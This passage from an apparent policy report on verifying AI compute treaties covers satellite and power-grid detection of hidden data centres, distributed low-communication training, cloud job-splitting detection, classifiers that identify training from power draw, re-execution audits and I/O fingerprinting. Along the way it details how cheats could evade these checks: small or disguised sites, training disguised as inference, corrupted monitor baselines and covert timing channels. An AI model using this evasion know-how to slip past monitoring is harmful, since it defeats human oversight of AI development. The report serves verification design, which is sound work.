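So an agreement that banned only runs of 10^27 FLOP could rely on satellites for much of its search for hidden sites. A hidden site for a 10^26 run would be near the limit of what Clymer's software could find, and at 10^25 or below a single site could pass for an ordinary commercial building. The MIRI draft's limits are all in this lowest range.

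### Why there is no single detection limit

The table assumes that the cheat wants to finish within a year. A more patient cheat could use half as many chips for twice as long, which would cut the power needed for 10^26 FLOP to about 5 megawatts. But developers elsewhere keep improving their methods and chips, so a model that takes too long to train may be out of date when it is finished. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) therefore gives inspectors two years to find a covert project.

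Chips also do more work with the same electricity each year. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the work of 5,000 H100s would need only 2.3 megawatts by late 2026. Epoch's figures suggest somewhat slower progress. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the capacity of about 1,019,000 H100s and 824 megawatts of IT power, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, the work of 5,000 H100s would need 4 megawatts. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent by 2028, which would lower the requirement to 2.2 megawatts.

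A detection limit measured in megawatts therefore lets more training go undetected every year, even if the satellites and software get no worse. A treaty that stopped chip production would largely stop this increase. Until production stopped, the limit would favour cheats with the newest chips over those with old ones.

Ordinary industry makes detection harder too. An inspectorate with access to electricity records could look for customers whose consumption stays high and steady day and night, as a data centre's usually does. At 10 megawatts, the candidates would include between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide, according to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, along with smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and Bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 Bitcoin mines in the United States. At 100 kilowatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and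 millions of American businesses use similar amounts of power.

Suppose a test of electricity records catches 95 per cent of hidden AI sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other customers. If there is one hidden site among 1,000 large industrial customers, the test will flag about ten innocent ones, and inspectors can visit them all. Among a million medium-sized businesses, it would flag about 10,000. The inspectorate could require stronger evidence before flagging a business, but it would then miss more hidden sites. The smallest site it can find therefore depends partly on how many innocent businesses it is willing to inspect.

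Those error rates are invented for the example, and nobody has good real ones. Ansari found in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms, and argued that regulators need such figures before they rely on it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, from November, estimates how many random physical inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. If the cheat has only one site, the IAEA's sampling formula implies that inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the candidates for the same chance of finding it.

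The November paper also considers a cheat who hides the chips inside another business. It counts a site as a possible host if the site uses, on average, more than five times as much electricity as the hidden cluster. By this rule, a cheat could hide 16 H100s in any business that uses more than about 100 kilowatts. The 5,000-chip cluster would need a host that uses more than 30 megawatts, such as a steelworks or a large chemical plant. There are far fewer of these, so inspectors could watch them more closely.

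If a cheat generates power on site, it doesn't appear in the grid's records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for training, though not easily. A factory that powered a hidden load from its own generator would burn more fuel than its normal output could explain, but inspectors would need the fuel records to notice.

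### Hiding a large site

Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that went to enough trouble might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult. The number of untraced chips sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

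Removing the heat is one of the main difficulties in hiding a site of this size, and putting the site in the sea might solve it. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 per cent of them failed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which would draw about 150 megawatts, more than 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule. They conclude that satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water.

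Building it would be much harder to hide. The capsules need the kind of steel pressure vessels that submarine yards make, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay the power cable, and the commercial ones carry transponders that broadcast their positions.

Maintenance would also be a problem. Unexpected faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run 419 times, or about once every three hours. Technicians on land can often fix such a fault by unplugging a network connection and plugging it back in. They would have to raise a seabed capsule first, unless it had enough spare connections to do without repairs. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheater would be more likely to use an underground site, or one disguised as another kind of industry.

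An underground data centre still needs cables to bring in power, and vents or cooling water to remove heat. Only nearby sensors could pick up vibrations from its pumps and fans, and the owner could dampen them. Like the magnetic field of a centrifuge plant, these vibrations could help confirm a suspicion but would be of little use in a wide search.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers can also change what an existing model does with far less computing than it took to create. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose somebody downloads a model with 70 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as a thousand books. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives

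6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

which 16 H100s could finish in under two hours. The same cluster would need about fifty years to reach 10^25.

Reinforcement learning usually takes more computation. The model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes another six, so the total is roughly 8 × weights × tokens. If the 70-billion-weight model made a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the total would be 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about ten days on 16 H100s. In practice it would take longer, because chips run well below their peak speed when they generate text.

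The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for its R1 model and an experimental predecessor took 512 chips about 278 hours. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections. They would have drawn about 0.6 megawatts for less than twelve days. The original training of the underlying model needed 2,048 of these chips, or about 2.5 megawatts, for around two months. A secret project of the same size would have been smaller than anything Clymer's software reliably found.

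In their MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues try to deal with this by setting a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. They rely on a cap of 16 unmonitored H100s to make banned runs impractically slow. The cap does this for new models, but 16 H100s would pass the limit for existing models in six months. Lowering the cap could close the gap, but it would mean monitoring many more small owners.

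Some reinforcement learning runs are large, however. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the initial training, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. An outsider could hardly overlook a site of that size, but satellite images wouldn't show which kind of training was happening there.

### The largest sites of 2026

Frontier developers work at a scale that is easy to see. In late 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Including cooling and other overheads, they could draw 19.6 gigawatts, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips.

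If all of Colossus 2 were used to train one model at 40 per cent utilisation, it would take 26 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. The hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would need 16 years. A state training in secret at 6 megawatts therefore can't keep up with competitors that train openly with hundreds of times as much power, unless it finds much better methods. This is reassuring if an agreement is meant to stop anyone from getting ahead of the frontier, but less so if it bans a fixed level of capability, because the computing needed to reach that level keeps falling.

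The visibility of the largest sites also helps only in finding undeclared ones. Inside a known data centre, even a very large training run may leave no outward sign. Colossus 2 could pass 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about six hours. Epoch estimates that large AI sites typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so six busy hours would not stand out.

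## Training spread over many small sites

An outsider can notice a large data centre because so many chips are in one place. In distributed training, a developer trains one model on chips at several sites, which exchange data over a network. If each site is small enough, none of them stands out. Until recently, ordinary internet connections were too slow for training large models this way, but new training methods have changed that.

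### Why training has favoured one building

Usually, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. At each step, every group calculates an adjustment to each weight, and the groups average their adjustments before starting the next step so that the copies stay identical. For a model with 72 billion weights, each group produces 288 gigabytes of adjustments per step at four bytes each, and a training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

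Training across many chips requires very fast links. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes a second, with delays of a few microseconds. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the rate between servers, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

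Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take over home connections if the method were not adapted to their slower speeds. With an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of data for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days. The training run would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

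Because the chips must wait for one another at each step, one slow or broken chip also delays all the others. In a single building, technicians can swap it for a spare.

The largest developers have nevertheless begun to use several data centres at once, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Splitting a training run in this way does little to hide it, because each data centre is large. Small sites with ordinary connections are a bigger problem for inspectors.

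### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which lets each site work alone for much longer. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round, and compresses this list of changes.
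4. The sites exchange their compressed lists and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the weights it started with, so all the copies are identical again.

Compared with exchanging everything after every step, the traffic falls by roughly H times the compression factor:

average traffic per step = size of a full update ÷ (H × compression factor).

The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Later versions use fewer steps and compress more. The model described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) was trained with 30 steps between exchanges. Each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block, each rounded to 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send it in full at 32 bits per number,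 a compression factor of about 146.

A site sends about 2 gigabytes every 30 steps instead of 288 gigabytes after every step, which reduces the total data sent by a factor of 30 × 146, or about 4,400. The site also records the changes it left out and adds most of that remainder to the next round's list, so it eventually sends a small change that keeps recurring.

### What more sites cost

While the sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and the average of several good sets of weights can be worse than any one of them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys. The point halfway between them may be on the hill that separates the valleys.

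The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, reaching the same result would take 2.25 times as much computation at 64 sites as at one, and about six times as much at 10,000. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has published a training run with anywhere near 10,000 copies. Experiments that Rahman cites suggest that larger models lose less than small ones.

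A developer can make up for the loss with more chips or more time, but either one increases the risk of discovery if the developer has something to hide.

### What developers have trained this way

Several groups have trained models over the internet using chips from many contributors. Kryś and colleagues call such training decentralised when no central organisation coordinates it, though existing projects still have some central parts. The table shows three of the best-documented runs.

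| Model | Weights | Training data | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 sites per round, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs |

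All three used enough compute to require approval and monitoring under the MIRI draft treaty (10^22 FLOP), but not enough to fall under its ban on new models (10^24 FLOP). Covenant-72B used about half of the ban's threshold.

Covenant-72B's sites computed for 20 minutes in each round and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were working about 94 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 82 per cent. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run. A program tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they improved the model, which made it harder to submit junk or copy someone else's work.

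The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights scored 65.6 per cent, although it had trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models learned from different data. The results are good evidence that the method works with 72 billion weights, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was years behind the frontier.

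Pluralis-8B used a different method, for participants whose hardware is too small to hold a whole model. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, so each contributor held only one, and compressed the intermediate results passed between stages about a hundredfold. Contributors left 607 times during the 40-day run, and others took their places. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a conventional H100 cluster.

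Google DeepMind has gone furthest in showing that training at separate sites need not reduce a model's quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can generally provide. The sites don't have to wait for one another, so training continues if one of them fails. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method produced an average benchmark score of 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits a second, while conventional training needed 198.

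Google's test involved a few well-connected sites under one owner, which is much easier than coordinating hundreds of small ones. But it showed that different generations of chips can train the same model together without reducing its quality, so older chips remain useful.

### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. The internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B came out three months later, but its size was within the range Epoch AI had counted, so it isn't evidence that the 20-fold growth has continued. The Colossus 2 data centre could do all the computation used to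 train Covenant-72B in about 18 minutes.

Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow considerably but is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. To gauge the limits, it looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, which would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. The Bitcoin network had equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt.

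The gap between distributed training and the frontier matters less for a treaty with a fixed compute limit. A developer would need only about twice Covenant-72B's compute to break the MIRI draft's ban on new models, however far the frontier had advanced.

### A limit for each site

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and satellites could not find a site that small. A limit on the number of chips at each site also does not limit the total number of chips, because the number of sites can still grow.

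Scher and colleagues anticipated this in their draft, which treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 gigabits a second is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The links in Google's four-region test were much slower than that. The third condition would still make a distributed training run illegal, but an inspector who found one small site would have to show that it was working with others, which its owner could deny.

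Rahman, who works at MIRI, used a simulator based on published experiments and found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with sites below the registration limit. The cost would rise sharply with the size of the training run, and the results for the largest runs extrapolate far beyond anything researchers have tested.

Publicly known training runs have been more modest. Eight Nvidia Blackwell B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every site that trained Covenant-72B would have had to register under the MIRI draft. Pluralis-8B relied mostly on much smaller contributors, but it used about a fortieth of the compute at which the draft's ban begins.

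In April 2026 MIRI amended its definition so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In DiLoCo every site holds a complete copy of the model, so a site's memory limits the model's size. The old definition covered only computing power, so an unregistered site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed could have held a much larger model than 16 H100s can. Under the new limit, a cheat would have to train a smaller model than is efficient or divide a larger one among several sites, which adds traffic and wastes computation.

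MIRI estimated that the amendment would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, put the extra cost at about 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A wealthy state could afford either increase. The extra sites may help inspectors more than the extra cost, because they mean more purchases, leases and technicians who might talk.

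### Following chips and money

A training run spread over many sites needs at least as many chips as one at a single site, and usually more, because of the losses from averaging and compression. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips wherever they are, with a registry and location checks. If many chips stopped responding to the checks at about the same time, that would be a warning sign. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that export controls on chips remain relevant, since the new methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need.

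The weakness of a registry with location checks is the existing stock of chips. Many older chips cannot support the checks, and Google's results suggest that a cheat could combine them with newer ones. Millions of the chips in Epoch AI's data also have no known owner. Rahman rates such a registry as highly effective against private groups but only moderately effective against states.

Purchases leave financial records even when the chips go to many addresses. Rahman compares this to structuring, in which bank customers break a large transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. Investigators already know how to look for structuring. Hardware for a large distributed run would cost millions to billions of dollars, which a private company in a market economy would struggle to hide. A government that buys through its own agencies would be able to hide the spending more easily.

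Rahman is much less hopeful about watching internet traffic. Most of it is encrypted, and low-communication training sends so little data that its traffic can resemble ordinary use. Covenant-72B's 2 gigabytes per round work out to an average upload rate of about 12 megabits a second from each site, less than streaming a film in 4K requires.

### Recognising split jobs in the cloud

Cloud companies can observe much more than an internet provider can, because they run the machines. A customer who wanted to avoid a reporting threshold might divide one training run among several accounts or companies, with the parts running in sequence or at the same time. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to link the parts of such a run.

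The cloud company first checks each job's total number of operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its servers. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three, and as possible training if it exceeds only some of them. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, so that the parts of a divided run still exceed it. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

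The next step is to add up the suspicious jobs. If one customer's jobs follow each other, their operations count together. Jobs that run at the same time count together if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total number of operations or the combined speed is too high, the customer is inspected. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can't defeat these tests, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

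Their argument holds only if fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and if those companies verify their customers' identities and share reports with each other or a regulator. Seferis and Fist think most of the necessary data already exists, but Kryś and colleagues found that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. The proposal also does not cover chips that a developer owns.

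Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a training run exchanged almost no data. They cited experiments that had cut traffic by a factor of about 500, and judged that even a cut of 1,000 times or more would leave a noticeable amount for a frontier model. Covenant-72B's training run has since cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400. They would set the limit on data exchange a few orders of magnitude below what conventional training needs, so whether it caught a run like Covenant-72B's would depend on the exact figure.

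### Whether anyone can govern distributed computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that what people call AI is a general function of the world's networked computers and has been present in some form since the 1950s, so there is no separate thing called AI to regulate. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, he argues that governing AI would require awareness of "nearly all manifestations of computing". As Ansari reports the argument, this would take total control of distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

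Proposed AI treaties would cover only data-centre chips from a few manufacturers, leaving out most of the world's computers. Whether that is enough depends on how much training developers can do on other hardware, and Pluralis-8B shows that they can do some on consumer GPUs.

A network of volunteers is hard to keep secret because it has to recruit them, and inspectors could read its website or join it themselves. Kryś and colleagues worry more that nobody could shut down such a network if it had no central operator. The projects so far have still relied on central services. Pluralis-8B had a single gatekeeper that admitted new machines, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from the American company Cloudflare, so a government could have ordered whoever ran these services to stop. If a later network managed without such services, stopping it would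 mean finding the individual owners of the GPUs, many of which could be in ordinary gaming computers.

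## Telling what a chip is computing

In January 2023 IAEA inspectors took swipe samples at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Some of the particles were 83.7 per cent uranium-235. Iran blamed fluctuations in the process, but the particles showed that the plant had gone well above the declared level, at least briefly. A chip that has just finished a forbidden training run carries no such trace. Its memory empties when the power goes off, or the next job overwrites it, and the silicon is unchanged. Even an inspector who has located every chip must therefore observe the computation while it happens or check records made at the time.

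In a single day, the same chip can train a language model, use it to answer customers' questions, and run a weather forecast or value a bank's bonds.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem at a known data centre into two questions: whether the operator's declared jobs ran as described, and whether the chips did anything else.

### Reading the power cable

Inference only runs data forwards through the model, while training also works backwards and updates the weights. These steps put different loads on a chip's arithmetic units, memory and network links. A program called a classifier can learn to recognise the differences from labelled recordings of power use, network traffic and utilisation. It labels a workload as, for example, "training", "inference" or "not AI", without needing access to the operator's code or data.

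According to Ansari, classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a computing cluster at MIT. The test covered ten kinds of model. The cluster's users had no reason to hide what they were doing, and as of April 2026, Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who did have a reason. Ansari warned that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

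Three studies have since tested classifiers against disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that GPUs already report, such as power and temperature. Its classifier averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across twenty families of disguise, but it caught only 43 per cent of training that used the most difficult one. A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that passes on these readings and could make it report false figures.

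Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that software by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, even on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training is a dip in power use when the chip updates the weights, because the chip spends much of that time waiting for its memory.

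Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. But they wrote the rule knowing which disguise it had to catch, so this result is weaker evidence about untried disguises.

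Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a program that learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything that doesn't match. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

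Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. Kimpson's experiment could not test this, because it used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights.

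The method also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out something the operator legitimately does, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so inspectors can tell that something is wrong. But if the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves to see whether the monitor raises an alarm, although Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

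Even a correct label of "training" doesn't show which model a chip is training or on what data, so Baker and colleagues consider classification too coarse for rules that prohibit particular kinds of training or use. Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary between training and inference. As a rule of thumb, it takes eight operations per weight for each token, and a quarter of them go into generating text, which is inference. Scher and Thiergart think classification would probably be difficult against a state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record correctly labelled examples.

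### Running a sample of the work again

Inspectors can check a declared job by repeating part of it. During a training run, the developer regularly saves the weights, along with a record of the code and data used since the last save. It gives the inspectors a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the contents. Changing the file changes the hash, so the developer can't rewrite the record later, but the hash doesn't reveal what the file contains. The inspectors then choose a few intervals at random, load the weights from the start of each, repeat the training and compare the result with the next saved weights.

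The same approach works for inference, where inspectors can repeat a sample of customers' requests, and for a physics simulation, where they can rerun the steps between two saved states. If a fraction f of the declared jobs is false and inspectors check n of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 per cent of the jobs are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300).

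| Share of jobs that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The number of jobs that need to be re-run is almost the same whether the data centre ran a hundred thousand jobs or a billion, as long as the checks cover only a small part of the total. Re-execution therefore takes only a small share of a large operator's computing.

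The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which jobs the inspectors will choose, and that every job is on the list. A job that the operator never declared can't be selected, so inspectors can use re-execution to confirm that the declared jobs are genuine, but not that there were no others. The formula also gives every job equal weight, though one large training run may use more computation than a million chat requests. Inspectors can correct for this by picking chip-hours at random and checking the job that was running in each.

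It also assumes that a false job always fails the check. If half of them passed, 300 checks would have only a 78 per cent chance of catching fraud in 1 per cent of jobs. Baker and colleagues worry that a developer could construct records that pass inspection without doing the declared work. Possible defences include making the developer use training data in a random order, and testing whether each saved model has memorised the data it should have been trained on most recently. Researchers have done few experiments with these defences. A random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training.

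Finally, an inspection has to pass jobs that were reported honestly. Two runs of the same program on AI chips can differ slightly, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. According to Baker and colleagues, operators can control this with little overhead for inference, and in some training experiments the differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Without such controls, inspectors have to allow for some differences between runs.

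If one honest job in a thousand failed its check by accident, a round of 300 checks would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation. But excusing every mismatch as a fault would let cheats pass off violations as faults too. The draft therefore calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

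### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors can look for undeclared jobs by using a method from nuclear accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days, and inspectors can ask the operator to account for all of them. Any hours not used by declared jobs are the equivalent of material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant. The chips may have been idle or running a hidden job during those hours, and inspectors can tell which with a power meter on the server.

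The inputs are the number of chips, readings of when they were active, and declarations that inspectors have checked by re-execution. In the simplest of the three versions that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors calculate how long each declared job should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the difficult number. Suppose the operator of those 10,000 chips, all H100s, declares a single training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run needs 6.9 million chip-hours, which accounts for nearly the whole month. If the operator can reach 50 per cent, the run needs only 5.6 million. The 1.6 million chip-hours left in the month would be enough for another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the amount at which the MIRI draft treaty's ban begins.

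Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume operators are very efficient. This makes it harder to hide a second job, but it also means that an honest operator with slow software can't explain all of its chips' running time. They suggest giving such operators technical help, and perhaps compensation for sharing technology. The estimate remains difficult because utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

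Another version estimates the number of operations from electricity use. But the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format, memory traffic, and the chip's temperature and age. When Meta trained Llama 3, the time of day changed the speed by 1 to 2 per cent. Training software also repeats some calculations to save memory, so the chip performs more operations than the declared run requires.

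The remaining version compares each chip's power pattern with the one expected from the declared job. Kimpson's experiment is an early test of this on a single chip.

Small errors matter at the largest sites. At Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, an error of 1 per cent could hide the work of 11,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. To rule out one hidden run of that size in a year, accounts of the site's computing would have to be accurate to within about 0.007 per cent, compared with the roughly 1 per cent the IAEA expects at a plutonium plant. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on outside measurements have significant error bars, and recommend them for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

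The accounts also have to include jobs that have nothing to do with AI, such as weather forecasts and a bank's bond calculations. Inspectors could rerun a sample of these jobs, examine their code or ask the operator to move them to other kinds of chip. Some are easy to verify, such as cryptocurrency mining, whose results take far less work to check than to produce. A weather agency may be willing to show inspectors everything, but a bank probably won't want to reveal how it trades.

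### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the data centre's outside connections instead of its individual chips. The system, combined with the audits in Cankaya's draft, works as follows:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world copy the traffic and calculate hashes of it.
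2. The inspectors receive only the hashes and record when each one arrived. The operator stores the traffic itself.
3. The inspectors later select some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator puts the corresponding traffic, and whatever else is needed to repeat the computation, into a sealed computer facility.
5. Computers there confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, and that the declared model produces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.
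6. The facility releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

This gives inspectors a list of jobs to re-execute, which the operator can't shorten afterwards. The operator might still run a secret job inside the building, but couldn't get the results out over the cables without leaving a record. Programs could hide information in the timing of messages or in network traffic fields that they can fill in freely, so the proposed device evens out the timing and rewrites those fields.

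Rival governments probably won't trust a chip that the other side designed, so Cankaya and colleagues propose a system that doesn't rely on a processor both must trust. It uses passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, so that each side can watch the same signal with its own equipment. They designed the system for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

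The proposal has demanding conditions. Guards, cameras or inspectors must make sure that there are no other cables or transmitters and that nobody carries the results out on a disk. The operator must also store all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. The proposal focuses on data centres that serve language models to customers and does not include a search for undeclared sites.

Taps inside the data centre could give more direct evidence of what the chips are computing, but they would have to handle much more data. According to Baker and colleagues, links between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are faster still, so inspectors could keep only random samples. Working out from those samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

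### Slowing the links between chips

An agreement could make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors wouldn't have to find out what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Text inference would still work, because the questions a group receives and the answers it sends back are small. Conventional training across many groups would be impractical, because the groups would have to exchange a full set of adjustments to the model at every step. Inspectors would need to check the cables and network equipment but not the operator's code.

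A group that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, needs to send 0.4 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full set of adjustments for a model with 72 billion weights (288 gigabytes) would take more than eight days.

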